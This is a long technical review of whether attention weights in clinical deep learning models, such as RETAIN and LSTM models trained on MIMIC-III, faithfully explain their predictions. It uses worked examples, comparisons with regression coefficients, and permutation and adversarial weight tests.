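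Clinical papers often treat the weights as if each hidden state held information from only its own time step. Lam, Thapa and colleagues (2022), in *Multitask Learning With Recurrent Neural Networks for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome Prediction*, trained a network on records from five hospitals to predict a severe form of lung failure and related conditions, and tested it on records from two others. The network processes up to 64 steps of 20 minutes through four stacked recurrent layers before the attention layer. The paper presents heat maps of the weights as a source of interpretability and describes attention as letting the network focus on specific parts of the input. But by the fourth layer, the state for 14:20 may reflect data from any earlier step in the sequence. The network also passes its last hidden state directly to the final layers, alongside the weighted average, so the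 prediction depends partly on information that doesn't pass through the attention weights.

In FIRST-ICU, the six hidden states represent the six hours the model is forecasting, so a high weight on hour 2 refers to a future hour rather than to any part of the patient's record.

The ATTAIN model multiplies each attention weight by a factor that shrinks as the event gets older. The resulting weights can't show exactly which past events drove a prediction, because they apply to the memory after each event, and that memory already includes earlier events. *Time-Aware and Power-Law Retention Gating Mechanisms in LSTMs*, a survey of networks for irregularly timed data, is therefore wrong to make the stronger claim that these weights show "exactly which past events and time intervals drove each prediction."

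*Intelligent glucose management in hospitalized patients* relies on a match between its model's attention weights and ward routine. The weights were high at 11:18, 11:48 and 12:48, which the paper interprets as the period after lunch, when doctors check how a meal has affected blood sugar. This match makes the weights plausible, but it is a weak test even of plausibility, because most hours of a hospital day come shortly before or after something clinically important.

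### RETAIN and its contribution formula

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) proposed RETAIN, a network that avoids the mixing by keeping the representation of each visit simple and using recurrent networks only to compute the weights. They presented it as an alternative to lists of risk factors, such as those from LASSO, which they called interpretable but less accurate because such lists ignore the order of events.

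The input xⱼ for visit j is a list of ones and zeros that records which diagnosis, drug and procedure codes appeared. RETAIN multiplies it by a learned matrix E to get a shorter list of numbers, vⱼ = E xⱼ, called the embedding. Nothing from other visits enters vⱼ. Two recurrent networks then read the embeddings from the latest visit back to the first. One produces a single weight αⱼ per visit, which softmax makes positive and forces to sum to one over the visits. The other produces a list of weights βⱼ, one for each number in the embedding. These pass through tanh, so they lie between −1 and 1 and don't have to sum to anything. The log-odds are

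z = b + Σⱼ αⱼ W(βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ)

where ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and W and b belong to the final layer. The embedding vⱼ is a sum over codes, in which each code k adds its own column Eₖ of the matrix, multiplied by its value xⱼₖ. Putting that sum into the formula and collecting the terms for one code at one visit gives its contribution:

contribution of code k at visit j = αⱼ W(βⱼ ⊙ Eₖ) × xⱼₖ

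A code's contribution in RETAIN has the same form as a variable's contribution in a LASSO model, a coefficient times a value, and in both models the contributions and the constant add up exactly to the log-odds. But LASSO uses the same coefficient for a variable in every patient, while RETAIN computes a new coefficient for each code at each visit of each patient.

The weights αⱼ alone can be misleading. Suppose the embedding is a single number, with W = 1, E = 2 and b = 0, and a patient has the same code at both visits.

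| | α | β | Contribution (α × W × β × E × x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First visit | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 × 1 × 0.1 × 2 × 1 = +0.14 |
| Second visit | 0.3 | −0.9 | 0.3 × 1 × (−0.9) × 2 × 1 = −0.54 |

The first visit has more than twice the attention weight of the second but about a quarter of the effect, in the opposite direction. Choi and colleagues write that the visits that contribute can easily be found by taking the largest α. Their contribution formula shows that this is wrong whenever the β weights differ enough.

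The same prediction can also result from different α weights. In the published NIPS reviews of *RETAIN* (2016), one reviewer pointed out that multiplying α by a constant and dividing β by it leaves the output unchanged. Softmax rules out doing this to every visit at once, since the α weights must sum to one, but one visit's weight can still rise while another's falls if the β weights change to compensate. With α weights of 0.1 and 0.9 and β weights of 0.7 and −0.3, the two contributions are again +0.14 and −0.54. The second visit now has nine times the attention weight of the first, and the patient's risk is the same 40%. The contributions stay the same because they depend on α and β only through their product. Anyone using RETAIN should therefore display the contributions and leave out the α weights.

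Each β weight applies to one number in the embedding, not to one code, although Choi and colleagues call them variable-level weights. Their heart failure model had 128 β weights for 615 groups of codes, so no single β weight corresponds to a diagnosis.

### What the formula holds fixed

Choi and colleagues derive the contribution by varying the input while keeping α and β fixed, but both depend on the input. Removing a code in RETAIN therefore also changes the weights on the remaining codes, whereas setting a variable to zero in a LASSO model without interactions removes only that variable's contribution.

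In the example, the formula implies that deleting the code from the second visit would raise the log-odds from −0.40 to +0.14, and the risk from 40% to 53%. But the recurrent networks would then read a different history. If they now gave the first visit an α of 0.9 and a β of 0.4, its contribution would rise to 0.72 and the risk to 67%. In the notation of calculus, the sensitivity of the log-odds to the second visit's input is

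dz/dx₂ = 2α₂β₂ + Σⱼ 2xⱼ × d(αⱼβⱼ)/dx₂

and the contribution formula includes only the first term. The rest is the effect that the code has by changing the weights. So the contributions are a correct account of how the final sum came out, and they may be a poor guide to what would have happened with different data.

The paper's case study of one patient shows how large the omitted part can be. The patient had several visits for skin problems, then an irregular heartbeat, heart valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries, and finally a diagnosis of heart failure. RETAIN predicted a risk of 24.7%. The skin codes contributed little and the recent heart codes contributed a lot, as a doctor would expect. When the researchers fed in the same visits in reverse order, the predicted risk fell to 9.0%. The codes were identical, so the whole drop came from changes in α and β. The list of contributions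 has no entry for the order of events, so its effect appears only as larger or smaller contributions from the codes.

Choi and colleagues then added two kinds of heart drugs to the record, and the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%. The drugs had negative contributions, but they also shrank the positive contributions of valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit. In a display of contributions, that second effect would appear under the diagnoses. They take the result as a sign that proper medication can reduce a patient's risk. The model can't support this, because a prescription may also predict lower risk by indicating that a cardiologist is looking after the patient.

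*Chain-of-Influence* (2025) still describes RETAIN's explanations as clear and intuitive. It criticizes later attention models for not tracing how an early event's effects pass through other variables. RETAIN's formula doesn't trace this either, because it holds fixed the influence of one code on the weight of another.

The design reduced accuracy little, if at all. On records of 3,884 heart failure patients and 28,903 controls from Sutter Health, a US hospital group, RETAIN and an ordinary recurrent network both had an AUC of 0.871, compared with 0.862 for a recurrent network with standard attention and 0.790 for logistic regression. The regression used only the number of times each code appeared. One NIPS reviewer called the comparison with the regression unfair, because there are standard ways to give a regression information about time, such as separate counts for recent and older visits.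 The same reviewer noted that the researchers used data from the 18 months before the diagnosis date, which nobody knows for a new patient. Other reviewers objected that a single patient was too little evidence of interpretability and that nobody had tested whether people understood the explanations.

RETAIN also suits some records better than others. It reads visits in order without their dates, although Choi and colleagues found that supplying the dates raised the AUC by 0.003. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) applied RETAIN to intensive care data recorded every five minutes, or 2,016 steps a week, to predict circulatory failure within the next 12 hours. Its importance scores varied smoothly over time but stayed in a narrow range, and high scores mostly appeared only after the failure had begun. Weights that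 must sum to one over 2,016 steps average 0.0005, which may partly explain the narrow range. Scores that rise this late are useless as a warning, but they don't prove that the scores are unfaithful, because the model itself may depend on what happens after onset and the study looked at only two patients.

### Weights over the days of an intensive care stay

Kaji, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events*, put the attention layer before the LSTM instead of after it, to get weights on the original variables without RETAIN's extra calculation. They used 56,841 intensive care stays of at least two days from MIMIC-III, cut off after 14 days, with one time step per day. They turned 119 items from the record into 225 inputs, such as the day's highest heart rate or whether the patient received a certain drug, and standardised them all.

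Each variable k has a list xₖ of 14 daily values. The network computes 14 weights from that list and multiplies the values by them:

aₖ = softmax(Wₖ xₖ), yₖ = aₖ ⊙ xₖ

The LSTM then takes the weighted values yₖ as input and outputs a probability for each day. Here a weight on day 3 applies to day 3's own measurement, because the model has not yet mixed measurements from different days. The weight's size still depends on the variable's values on all the other days the model has, including later ones.

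The researchers trained separate models for heart attack, sepsis and the use of vancomycin, an antibiotic. They recorded a heart attack on any day when troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, exceeded a threshold in a patient without chronic kidney disease. They defined sepsis as at least two abnormal signs among heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and white cell count in a patient with a diagnosis code for infection. Any dose of vancomycin counted as use. They removed troponin from the heart attack model's inputs and vancomycin from the vancomycin model's inputs.

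| Outcome | Same-day AUC | Next-day AUC | Next-day sensitivity | Next-day positives that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 0.952 | 0.876 | 57% | 50% |
| Heart attack | 0.834 | 0.823 | 68% | 2% |
| Vancomycin | 0.904 | 0.833 | 61% | 60% |

Only the next-day figures measure prediction. The same-day sepsis model's inputs included the vital signs that define sepsis, and Kaji and colleagues say its strong result was to be expected. Even the next-day figures cover every day of a stay, so a model gets credit for predicting that a patient with sepsis on Monday will still have it on Tuesday. The heart attack model learned only from patients who had a heart attack at some point, because training failed otherwise, and nearly all its positive predictions were wrong.

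For one patient with each outcome, the researchers listed the variables with the highest weights on the day of the event and the two days before. Nitroglycerin, a drug that widens blood vessels, stood out on the day of the heart attack. Before the sepsis, the list included ceftriaxone, an antibiotic, and ranitidine, which protects the stomach. Before the vancomycin, it included labetalol, which lowers blood pressure, phenylephrine, which raises it, and cefepime, another antibiotic.

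### Which numbers sum to one

These lists compare variables with each other, but the weights can't be used for that. In the model of Kaji and colleagues, each variable's 14 weights sum to one, however much the variable affects the prediction. Even if the LSTM ignored ranitidine completely, ranitidine's weights would still sum to one, and one day would still have the highest weight. A high weight for ranitidine on Tuesday means that the network scaled up Tuesday's value relative to ranitidine's values on other days. How much that value affects the prediction depends on thousands of other learned parameters.

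Which entry looks most important can depend on which weights are made to sum to one. The table shows three ways of applying softmax to the same four made-up scores.

| | Score | Sums to one over days | Sums to one over variables | Sums to one over everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, day 1 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 | **0.56** |
| Lactate, day 2 | 1 | 0.27 | **0.88** | 0.21 |
| Heart rate, day 1 | 1 | **0.88** | 0.27 | 0.21 |
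| Heart rate, day 2 | −1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Each method ranks a different entry first. When the weights sum to one over days, as in the model of Kaji and colleagues, heart rate on day 1 ranks first only because heart rate's other score is so low. In their abstract, they correctly describe the weights as highlighting the times when variables most influenced predictions, but in their discussion they say the weights directly identify the influential variables. *Facilitating the Development of Deep Learning Models with Visual Analytics* reuses the formula in models of heart failure and unplanned heart surgery, and describes attention as making a model focus on specific variables, although a softmax over time cannot select among variables.

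Short stays also distort the weights. The network in Kaji and colleagues' study fills missing days with zeros and masks them only after the attention layer. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so a patient who stayed four days also has weights on ten empty days, and the weights on the four actual days sum to less than one.

*TA-RNN* (Al Olaimat and Bozdag, 2024) instead describes a network with one set of weights that sums to one over visits and another that sums to one over the features within each visit. The network predicts which patients with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease. The features with the highest weights, averaged over patients and visits, were four scores from tests of memory, thinking and daily functioning, which agrees with earlier research. Comparing these weights makes more sense than comparing weights that don't share a total. But the network passes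 each feature's attention score through tanh before softmax, which confines it to between −1 and 1. One feature's weight can therefore never be more than e² ≈ 7.4 times another's in the same visit, even if the second feature is pure noise.

A fair ranking would also have to include the values that the weights multiply. Kaji and colleagues standardised their inputs, so a lactate exactly at the average is 0, and multiplying it by any weight gives 0. As with a regression coefficient, the weight alone does not give the input's contribution. This also matters to anyone who compares attention weights with regression coefficients, as Gandin, Scagnetto and colleagues (2021) did for heart patients in intensive care in *Interpretability of time-series deep learning models*.

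### Direction and proxy variables

Softmax weights are positive, so they don't show whether a measurement raises or lowers the predicted risk. Kaji and colleagues acknowledge that their weights don't show this without further analysis. Some other attention designs do show direction. RETAIN's contributions have a sign, and in *MGP-AttTCN*, a sepsis model, a positive attention weight means the feature raises the predicted probability.

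Because an attention weight has no direction, a reader can fit almost any explanation to a high one. In the average heat maps for sepsis, warfarin, which prevents blood clots, had high weights. Kaji and colleagues suggest that doctors may have been withholding it, because severe infection can disturb clotting. Lisinopril and furosemide, which both lower blood pressure, also had high weights, and Kaji and colleagues suggest that patients with low blood pressure from sepsis often receive them. But doctors would more often stop such drugs in a patient whose pressure is already low. The weights are compatible with the drugs being either given or withheld, so they are not evidence for one reading over the other.

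Kaji and colleagues conclude from the heat maps that the model was using treatments as proxies for decisions clinicians had already made. Nitroglycerin treats heart attacks, and ceftriaxone treats infection. Ranitidine doesn't treat sepsis, but intensive care doctors often give it to very ill patients to prevent stress ulcers. In the researchers' view, a tool built mainly on such inputs would "simply reflect the clinician's previous assessments back at them" and be useless as decision support.

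They are probably right, although the heat maps are weak evidence for it because the lists rank variables by weights that don't share a scale. The set-up of the study is more persuasive. The vancomycin model's inputs excluded vancomycin but included the other antibiotics that doctors give along with it or try first. The heart attack model's inputs included nitroglycerin, but many heart drugs are also long-term treatments, so they are a less clear sign of a new heart attack, and this model did worst. A direct test would be to retrain the models without any drug variables and measure how far the AUC falls. How much the proxies matter also depends on the user. A pharmacist estimating how much vancomycin the unit will need tomorrow could use the vancomycin model even if it relies on proxies.

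## Do attention weights and regression coefficients pick out the same variables?

Researchers sometimes check attention weights by comparing them with the coefficients of a regression fitted to the same patients. If a variable such as creatinine ranks near the top by both measures, they take this as a sign that the attention weights show what the network relies on. In two clinical studies that made this comparison, the top-ranked variables overlapped more than would usually happen by chance but still differed a lot. Even a closer match would be weak evidence about the network, because the coefficients describe a different model.

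### Intensive care: a correlation of 0.611

Gandin and colleagues selected 10,616 patients from MIMIC-III whose main diagnosis was cardiovascular. They used data from the first ten hours of intensive care to predict death within the next seven days; 6.6% of the patients died in that period. The network received 48 variables at ten hourly steps. Vital signs changed from hour to hour, but age, sex and the less frequently recorded clinical variables had a single value, repeated for all ten hours.

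They adapted the design of Kaji and colleagues, in which each variable's weights sum to one over time and so can't rank the variables. Gandin and colleagues applied softmax across the 48 variables at each hour t instead, and multiplied the inputs by the resulting weights before the LSTM:

aₜ = softmax(xₜWₜ), yₜ = aₜ ⊙ xₜ

To get one number per variable, they averaged each patient's weights over the ten hours, then took the median across all patients. Norepinephrine and phenylephrine, two drugs that raise blood pressure, ranked first and second, followed by creatinine and male sex.

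The comparison model was a logistic regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The researchers used tuning to choose between LASSO's penalty and one on squared coefficients, but they don't report which was selected. They summarised each variable that changed over time by its mean, SD, minimum and maximum, so heart rate, for example, had four coefficients but only one attention weight. Of the four, they kept the coefficient with the largest absolute value.

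The correlation between these coefficients and the attention weights was 0.611 (95% confidence interval 0.395 to 0.763). Squaring it shows that the two measures share 37% of their variance, with a range of 16% to 58% across the interval. Gandin and colleagues call the relationship "quite strong". They calculated it for only the first of their ten trained networks, so the interval doesn't reflect how much the correlation would vary between networks.

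A few extreme variables can also produce a correlation of this size. Suppose the two measures were unrelated across 46 of the 48 variables, and the other two variables were six SDs above the average of the rest on both measures. The correlation would be 0.60. The rank correlation would be only about 0.12 in that case, but the paper doesn't report a rank correlation.

Keeping only the largest of four coefficients favors changing variables, because they have four chances to get a large coefficient and constant variables have only one. The rule can also discard most of a variable's effect. In the invented heart rate example, it would keep the SD's coefficient of −0.03 and drop the positive coefficients for the mean and the maximum, which together had a larger effect when the last reading rose.

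### Heart failure: three variables out of ten

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable clinical prediction via attention-based neural network*, predicted which of 736 heart failure patients at a Beijing hospital would be readmitted within a year. Their network computes one softmax weight for each of 105 variables, multiplies the variables by the weights and passes the results to an ordinary neural network. It has no time steps. The table shows the top ten variables in each model, with the shared ones in bold. The number in brackets is the number of patients who had that variable among their ten highest attention weights.

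| Place | Attention network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **NT-proBNP** (736) | **NT-proBNP** |
| 2 | Calcium channel blocker (374) | **Systolic blood pressure** |
| 3 | Left atrial diameter (225) | Lactate dehydrogenase |
| 4 | Spironolactone (180) | Monocyte ratio |
| 5 | **Systolic blood pressure** (167) | Height |
| 6 | Sodium (146) | Diastolic blood pressure |
| 7 | Thickness of the wall between the ventricles (146) | Body mass index |
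| 8 | Left ventricular end-systolic volume (140) | Phosphorus |
| 9 | Anaemia (135) | Basophil ratio |
| 10 | **Platelet count** (126) | **Platelet count** |

Two random lists of ten from 105 variables would share about one variable on average, and three or more about 5% of the time. The overlap is therefore probably not due to chance, but much of it comes from NT-proBNP, a protein fragment that the heart releases under strain and that any reasonable model of heart failure should pick out. Among the other nine variables in each list, two or more matches would occur by chance about 17% of the time.

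Chen and colleagues also ranked the variables in the two lists differently. They ranked the regression's variables by absolute coefficient and the network's by the number of patients for whom each variable had one of the ten largest attention weights. Platelet count is on the network's list although it was in the top ten for only 17% of patients. A variable with a very large weight in a few patients could miss the list.

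### What a match can and can't show

A regression coefficient describes the regression, so using it as evidence about the network requires assuming that both models reach their predictions in roughly the same way, which is part of what the comparison was supposed to test.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) tested that assumption on 24 public datasets, three of them medical. It used SHAP to explain every model and compared the explanations only for cases where the models gave the same yes-or-no prediction. In a comparison of three types of model, the average rank correlation between SHAP values was 0.83 for two linear models, 0.55 for two neural networks and 0.51 for a linear model and a neural network. A linear model's explanations therefore matched a neural network's almost as well as a second network's did, though neither matched closely.

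The study's term for such models, "prediction-equivalent", overstates their similarity. One model could put a patient's risk at 51% and the other at 99%, and both would predict "yes". If two models gave the same risk for every possible input, their SHAP values would also be the same, provided the software used the same background data. The disagreements therefore reflect real differences between the models that the yes-or-no predictions do not show.

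Even when the two lists of variables match, both models may have learned the same misleading pattern, because they were fitted to the same records. For example, norepinephrine's high rank may partly reflect the doctors' judgement that a patient was in danger. A regression on those records would probably pick up the same proxy, so agreement between the lists would not reveal the problem.

Both studies also compare unsigned attention weights with absolute coefficients, so the correlation doesn't show whether a variable's effect has the same direction in both models. It would be the same if the network had learned that high creatinine lowers the risk of death. Both groups of researchers acknowledge that their weights have no sign. Gandin and colleagues show attention maps for two patients with heart failure. Oxygen saturation had the most attention in both, although the measurements recovered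 after the first hour in the patient who survived and stayed low in the one who died.

How much a variable affects the prediction also depends on the LSTM's parameters. An attention weight of 0.01 followed by an LSTM parameter of 50 has the same immediate effect as an attention weight of 0.10 followed by an LSTM parameter of 5. Nothing in training forces the model to represent a variable's importance in the attention layer rather than in the LSTM.

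### How far explanations usually disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers used the interviews to define measures of agreement. Feature agreement is the share of the top k variables that two lists have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same place. Chen and colleagues' lists have a feature agreement of 0.3. Their rank agreement is 0.2, because NT-proBNP is first and platelet count tenth in both. Sign agreement, which also requires the same direction, can't be calculated for attention weights.

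Krishna and colleagues applied six attribution methods, none of them attention, to several kinds of model. For an LSTM that sorted news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. The methods disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression. In 86% of responses, practitioners who were shown conflicting explanations either relied on arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted that they did not know how to choose.

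In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) had already criticised judging attention by its correlation with other explanation methods, which they call "agreement as evaluation". They used Kendall's correlation, the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Attention's correlation with five other methods averaged 0.17, and the correlation among those five averaged only 0.27. They conclude that such correlations can't measure an explanation's quality unless the true ranking is known. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) reaches the same conclusion.

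They are right that a low correlation doesn't show which method is wrong, but their averages combine two different results. For a transformer, a newer kind of network built mainly from attention, the other methods hardly agreed with each other (an average correlation of 0.11), so attention's 0.17 was not unusual. For the LSTM, the other methods had an average correlation of 0.43 with each other but only 0.18 with attention. This makes attention the outlier in the kind of network that many clinical studies use, though it doesn't prove that attention is unfaithful.

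Some disagreement is unavoidable because the methods measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement is informative only if both methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and alter the inputs in the same way. Attention weights and coefficients are far from meeting this condition. Even two accurate summaries of the same model can differ. In *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning* (2026), a study of thyroid nodules, the standardised coefficients of a logistic regression had a rank correlation of only 0.85 with the same regression's SHAP values. It would therefore be unreasonable to expect Gandin and colleagues to find a correlation of 1.

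High agreement can come from the methods being similar. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) measured overlap as the number of words two lists share divided by the number of distinct words across both lists. SHAP and LIME, which both alter the input, averaged 0.31. Two methods that use the network's gradients averaged 0.30, but SHAP and gradient-weighted attention averaged only 0.19. Chen and colleagues' lists share three of 17 distinct variables, which gives a score of 0.18. Developers can also train for agreement, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes, so a high score may just be a result of that training.

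Attention networks don't reliably match each other either. *Use of Attention Maps to Enrich Discriminability in Deep Learning Prediction Models* (Carrasco-Ribelles, Cabrera-Bean and colleagues, 2024) compared two attention designs for predicting death within a year, using about 250 variables from 500,000 people over 65 in Catalonia. One design had a single set of weights for the variables, and the other had a separate set for each year. They shared none, two, three or seven of their top ten variables, depending on how the network processed the inputs. Where they shared none, a regression with more than five of its top ten variables in common with one design would have had fewer than five in common with the other. Attention models can also rank variables similarly but weight visits differently. In *Chain-of-Influence*, two attention models of kidney disease both ranked diabetes first, but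 one concentrated its weight on the earliest and latest visits and the other spread it fairly evenly across visits.

### When a difference may be real

A mismatch between attention weights and coefficients may mean that the network has learned a relationship that a linear model can't represent. For example, high and low body temperatures are both dangerous, so the regression's coefficient for temperature can be near zero even when the network finds temperature useful for prediction. The network can also let a raised lactate count for more when blood pressure is low. Gandin and colleagues make this point, writing that full agreement with a complex non-linear model would make no sense.

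Researchers can then accept any result. Chen and colleagues count in their network's favour both the three variables it shared with the regression and the three heart ultrasound measurements that the regression missed. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (Taparugssanagorn, Särestöniemi and colleagues, 2026) makes a better comparison, between attention and SHAP in the same network. The two agreed on heart rate, mean arterial pressure, oxygen saturation and lactate. They partly disagreed on glucose and white cell count, and the researchers suggest that attention favours vital signs because staff record them more often. The researchers state that agreement strengthens the interpretation but that disagreement doesn't mean the model has failed. That is reasonable for any single variable, but if no result would count against the attention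 weights, the comparison isn't a test of them. Researchers could fix this by deciding beforehand how low a correlation would count as a failure.

Researchers who attribute a mismatch to non-linearity should also show that the non-linear model predicts better in new patients. *Building a SHAP interpretable prediction model for stroke-associated pneumonia* (2026) explains the difference between a random forest's SHAP ranking and a logistic regression's results by interactions that only the forest captures. But the forest's AUC fell from 1.000 on the training data to 0.704 on the validation data, where the regression reached 0.753. The forest had overfitted the training data, so some of its interactions may be noise.

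### What the attention network adds when accuracy is equal

Gandin and colleagues' network had an average AUC of 0.790, against 0.779 for the regression. The gap is smaller than the SD of the network's results over ten random splits of the data (0.015). In the heart failure study, the AUCs were 0.691 and 0.684, with SDs of about 0.04. Chen and colleagues report a statistically significant difference between their models, but they ran the test on the predicted labels. Such a test can show that the models flag different numbers of patients, but it can't show that one is right more often.

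With accuracy this close, the regression is the better choice for a hospital that wants an explanation, because its coefficients and contributions are exact. Attention weights add little when they agree with the regression, and someone has to check whether they are right when they don't. The attention layers also lowered discrimination in the Catalan study, where the network without them discriminated best.

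Gandin and colleagues argue that attention gives each patient an individual map, whereas a regression has fixed weights. But a variable's contribution to a regression's prediction also depends on the patient's value for it, so a regression can also show that oxygen saturation mattered most for one patient and creatinine for another. A network could offer more when a variable's effect depends on the rest of the patient's history. Gandin and colleagues point out that few of their variables changed over time, so the LSTM had little temporal information to use. They expect attention to be more useful with very large numbers of variables, but they didn't test this.

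A more flexible model is sometimes more accurate than a regression. *Nonlinear Association of Length of Stay with In-Hospital Mortality* (2026) compared a machine learning model with a regularised logistic regression in hospital patients with Alzheimer's disease. With information from admission only, the AUC was 0.780 for the machine learning model and 0.776 for the regression. With information from the whole stay, the AUCs were 0.828 and 0.784. A hospital using whole-stay information would therefore lose accuracy by choosing the regression, so it has a reason to want a trustworthy explanation of the machine learning model. For an attention network, such an explanation requires testing the weights inside the network, as *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) did by replacing them with log-odds scores from a logistic regression.

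## Does changing the attention weights change the prediction?

A direct way to test whether a network depends on its attention weights is to overwrite them after training and see whether the prediction changes. In networks that process clinical notes, the prediction usually changes very little. This is a good reason not to present a heat map of the weights as an explanation of the prediction. But the small change doesn't prove that the weights are unfaithful, because in a long record many different sets of weights give the same output, whatever the network has learned.

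### Shuffling the weights and searching for new ones

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that a heat map implies that the network made its prediction because of the words with large weights. If that is true, moving the weight to other words should change the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, the new heat map explains it as well as the old one, so neither gives the reason for the output. Their first example is a negative film review. The original heat map suggests that the network reacted to the word "waste". With very different weights that highlighted "was" instead, the network still gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive.

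They tested the argument in two ways. An invented network with four hourly hidden states can illustrate both. Its log-odds are the weighted average of the log-odds that each state would give alone.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Log-odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds from this state alone | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | | |
| Learned weights | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.4 | 60% |
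| One random shuffle | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 40% |
| Weights found by searching | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.4 | 60% |

In the permutation test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states and the last layer fixed, shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each input and took the median change in the output. In the invented network, half of all possible shuffles lower the predicted risk to 40% or less, so its prediction depends on the weights.

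In the adversarial test, they searched for the weights that differed most from the learned ones while moving the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights, α and β, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σₜ αₜ ln(αₜ/mₜ) + ½ Σₜ βₜ ln(βₜ/mₜ), where mₜ = (αₜ + βₜ)/2

This distance is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, ln 2 ≈ 0.69, when no time step has weight in both sets. The weights in the last row of the table are 0.22 away from the learned weights and give exactly the same risk. The invented network therefore passes the permutation test but fails the adversarial one.

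The real networks often failed both tests. For LSTMs on a range of text tasks, shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction, even when one word had a very large weight, and the search often found weights almost as different from the originals as possible. One exception was a network that predicted from MIMIC discharge summaries whether a patient had diabetes. When it predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only fairly similar alternatives. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are very reliable signs of diabetes, so the prediction drops when the network gives them too little weight. When the network predicted no diabetes, the weights could change freely with little effect on the prediction, which makes sense because the absence of a word has no particular location in the text.

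### The tests on hospital notes

Jain and Wallace worked with Ramin Mohammadi on a clinical version, *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*. They used MIMIC-III notes to predict readmission within 30 days of leaving intensive care, death within a year, and which of 25 acute conditions a patient had. They also used the records of 7,174 patients who had hip or knee replacements at Massachusetts General Hospital to predict readmission for complications within 30 days, separately for hips and knees.

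They first compared the attention weights with gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a word's input changed slightly. For the LSTM, the average Kendall correlation ranged from 0.24 for the acute conditions to 0.49 for knee patients with complications. If there are no ties, this means the two measures ranked 62% and about 75% of word pairs in the same order. A simpler projection network, which processes each word separately, had correlations of 0.55 to 0.89.

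Shuffling the attention weights or replacing them with adversarial ones left predictions the same in a large majority of cases for the LSTM, a convolutional network and the projection network. For one note about a patient with respiratory failure, very different weights changed the output only from 0.694 to 0.699. The paper concludes that treating attention weights as explanations of these predictions is unwarranted.

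The result for the projection network is a reason for caution about the test itself. In that network each weight applies to a single word, and the weights agreed fairly well with the gradients. If its predictions also barely change when the weights are very different, then a network can fail this test even when its attention weights are a reasonable guide to which words affect its predictions.

### Regression scores in place of attention

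The third experiment replaced the attention weights with numbers from a logistic regression on word counts. If the word at position t has the regression coefficient βₜ, its new weight is

αₜ = exp|βₜ| / Σₛ exp|βₛ|

A word with a coefficient of 2 or −2 therefore gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of a word with a coefficient of 0, regardless of the surrounding text. In one version, the researchers put these weights into the trained network when it made its predictions. In another, they trained a new network with these weights fixed from the start. The table gives the AUCs.

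| | Regression on word counts | LSTM without attention | Learned attention | Log-odds weights at test time | Log-odds weights in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Death within a year | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Knee complications | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Hip complications | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Acute conditions | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

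Adding an attention layer to an LSTM raised the AUC by 0.08 to 0.13, but the gain did not depend on learning the attention weights. A network trained with the regression's weights instead came within 0.01 of the learned version's AUC on three tasks and beat it on the other two.

The swap at test time reduced performance more than the AUC for death suggests. On average across alert thresholds, the share of flagged patients who died within the year fell from 47% to 41%, and the AUC for acute conditions fell by 0.05. The trained network therefore does use its own attention weights to some extent. Similar AUCs also don't guarantee similar predictions for individual patients. The plain regression was about as accurate as the attention network on every task, and here too it would have been easier to explain.

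### The case against the adversarial test

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that attention weights depend on the rest of the network. The attention layer computes them from the hidden states and is trained together with the other layers, so each part works only in combination with the others. Jain and Wallace froze everything else and substituted weights that the attention layer might never produce. The original weights were a candidate explanation because the network had learned to produce them, which is not true of the substitutes. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the network may be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights.

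*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) reports a stronger version of this objection, that nobody can change attention while keeping every other variable the same. This claim is too strong for the networks discussed here, which compute the hidden states before the weights, so software can overwrite the weights without changing the states. The main problem is that the resulting combination of states and weights may never occur when the network is in use.

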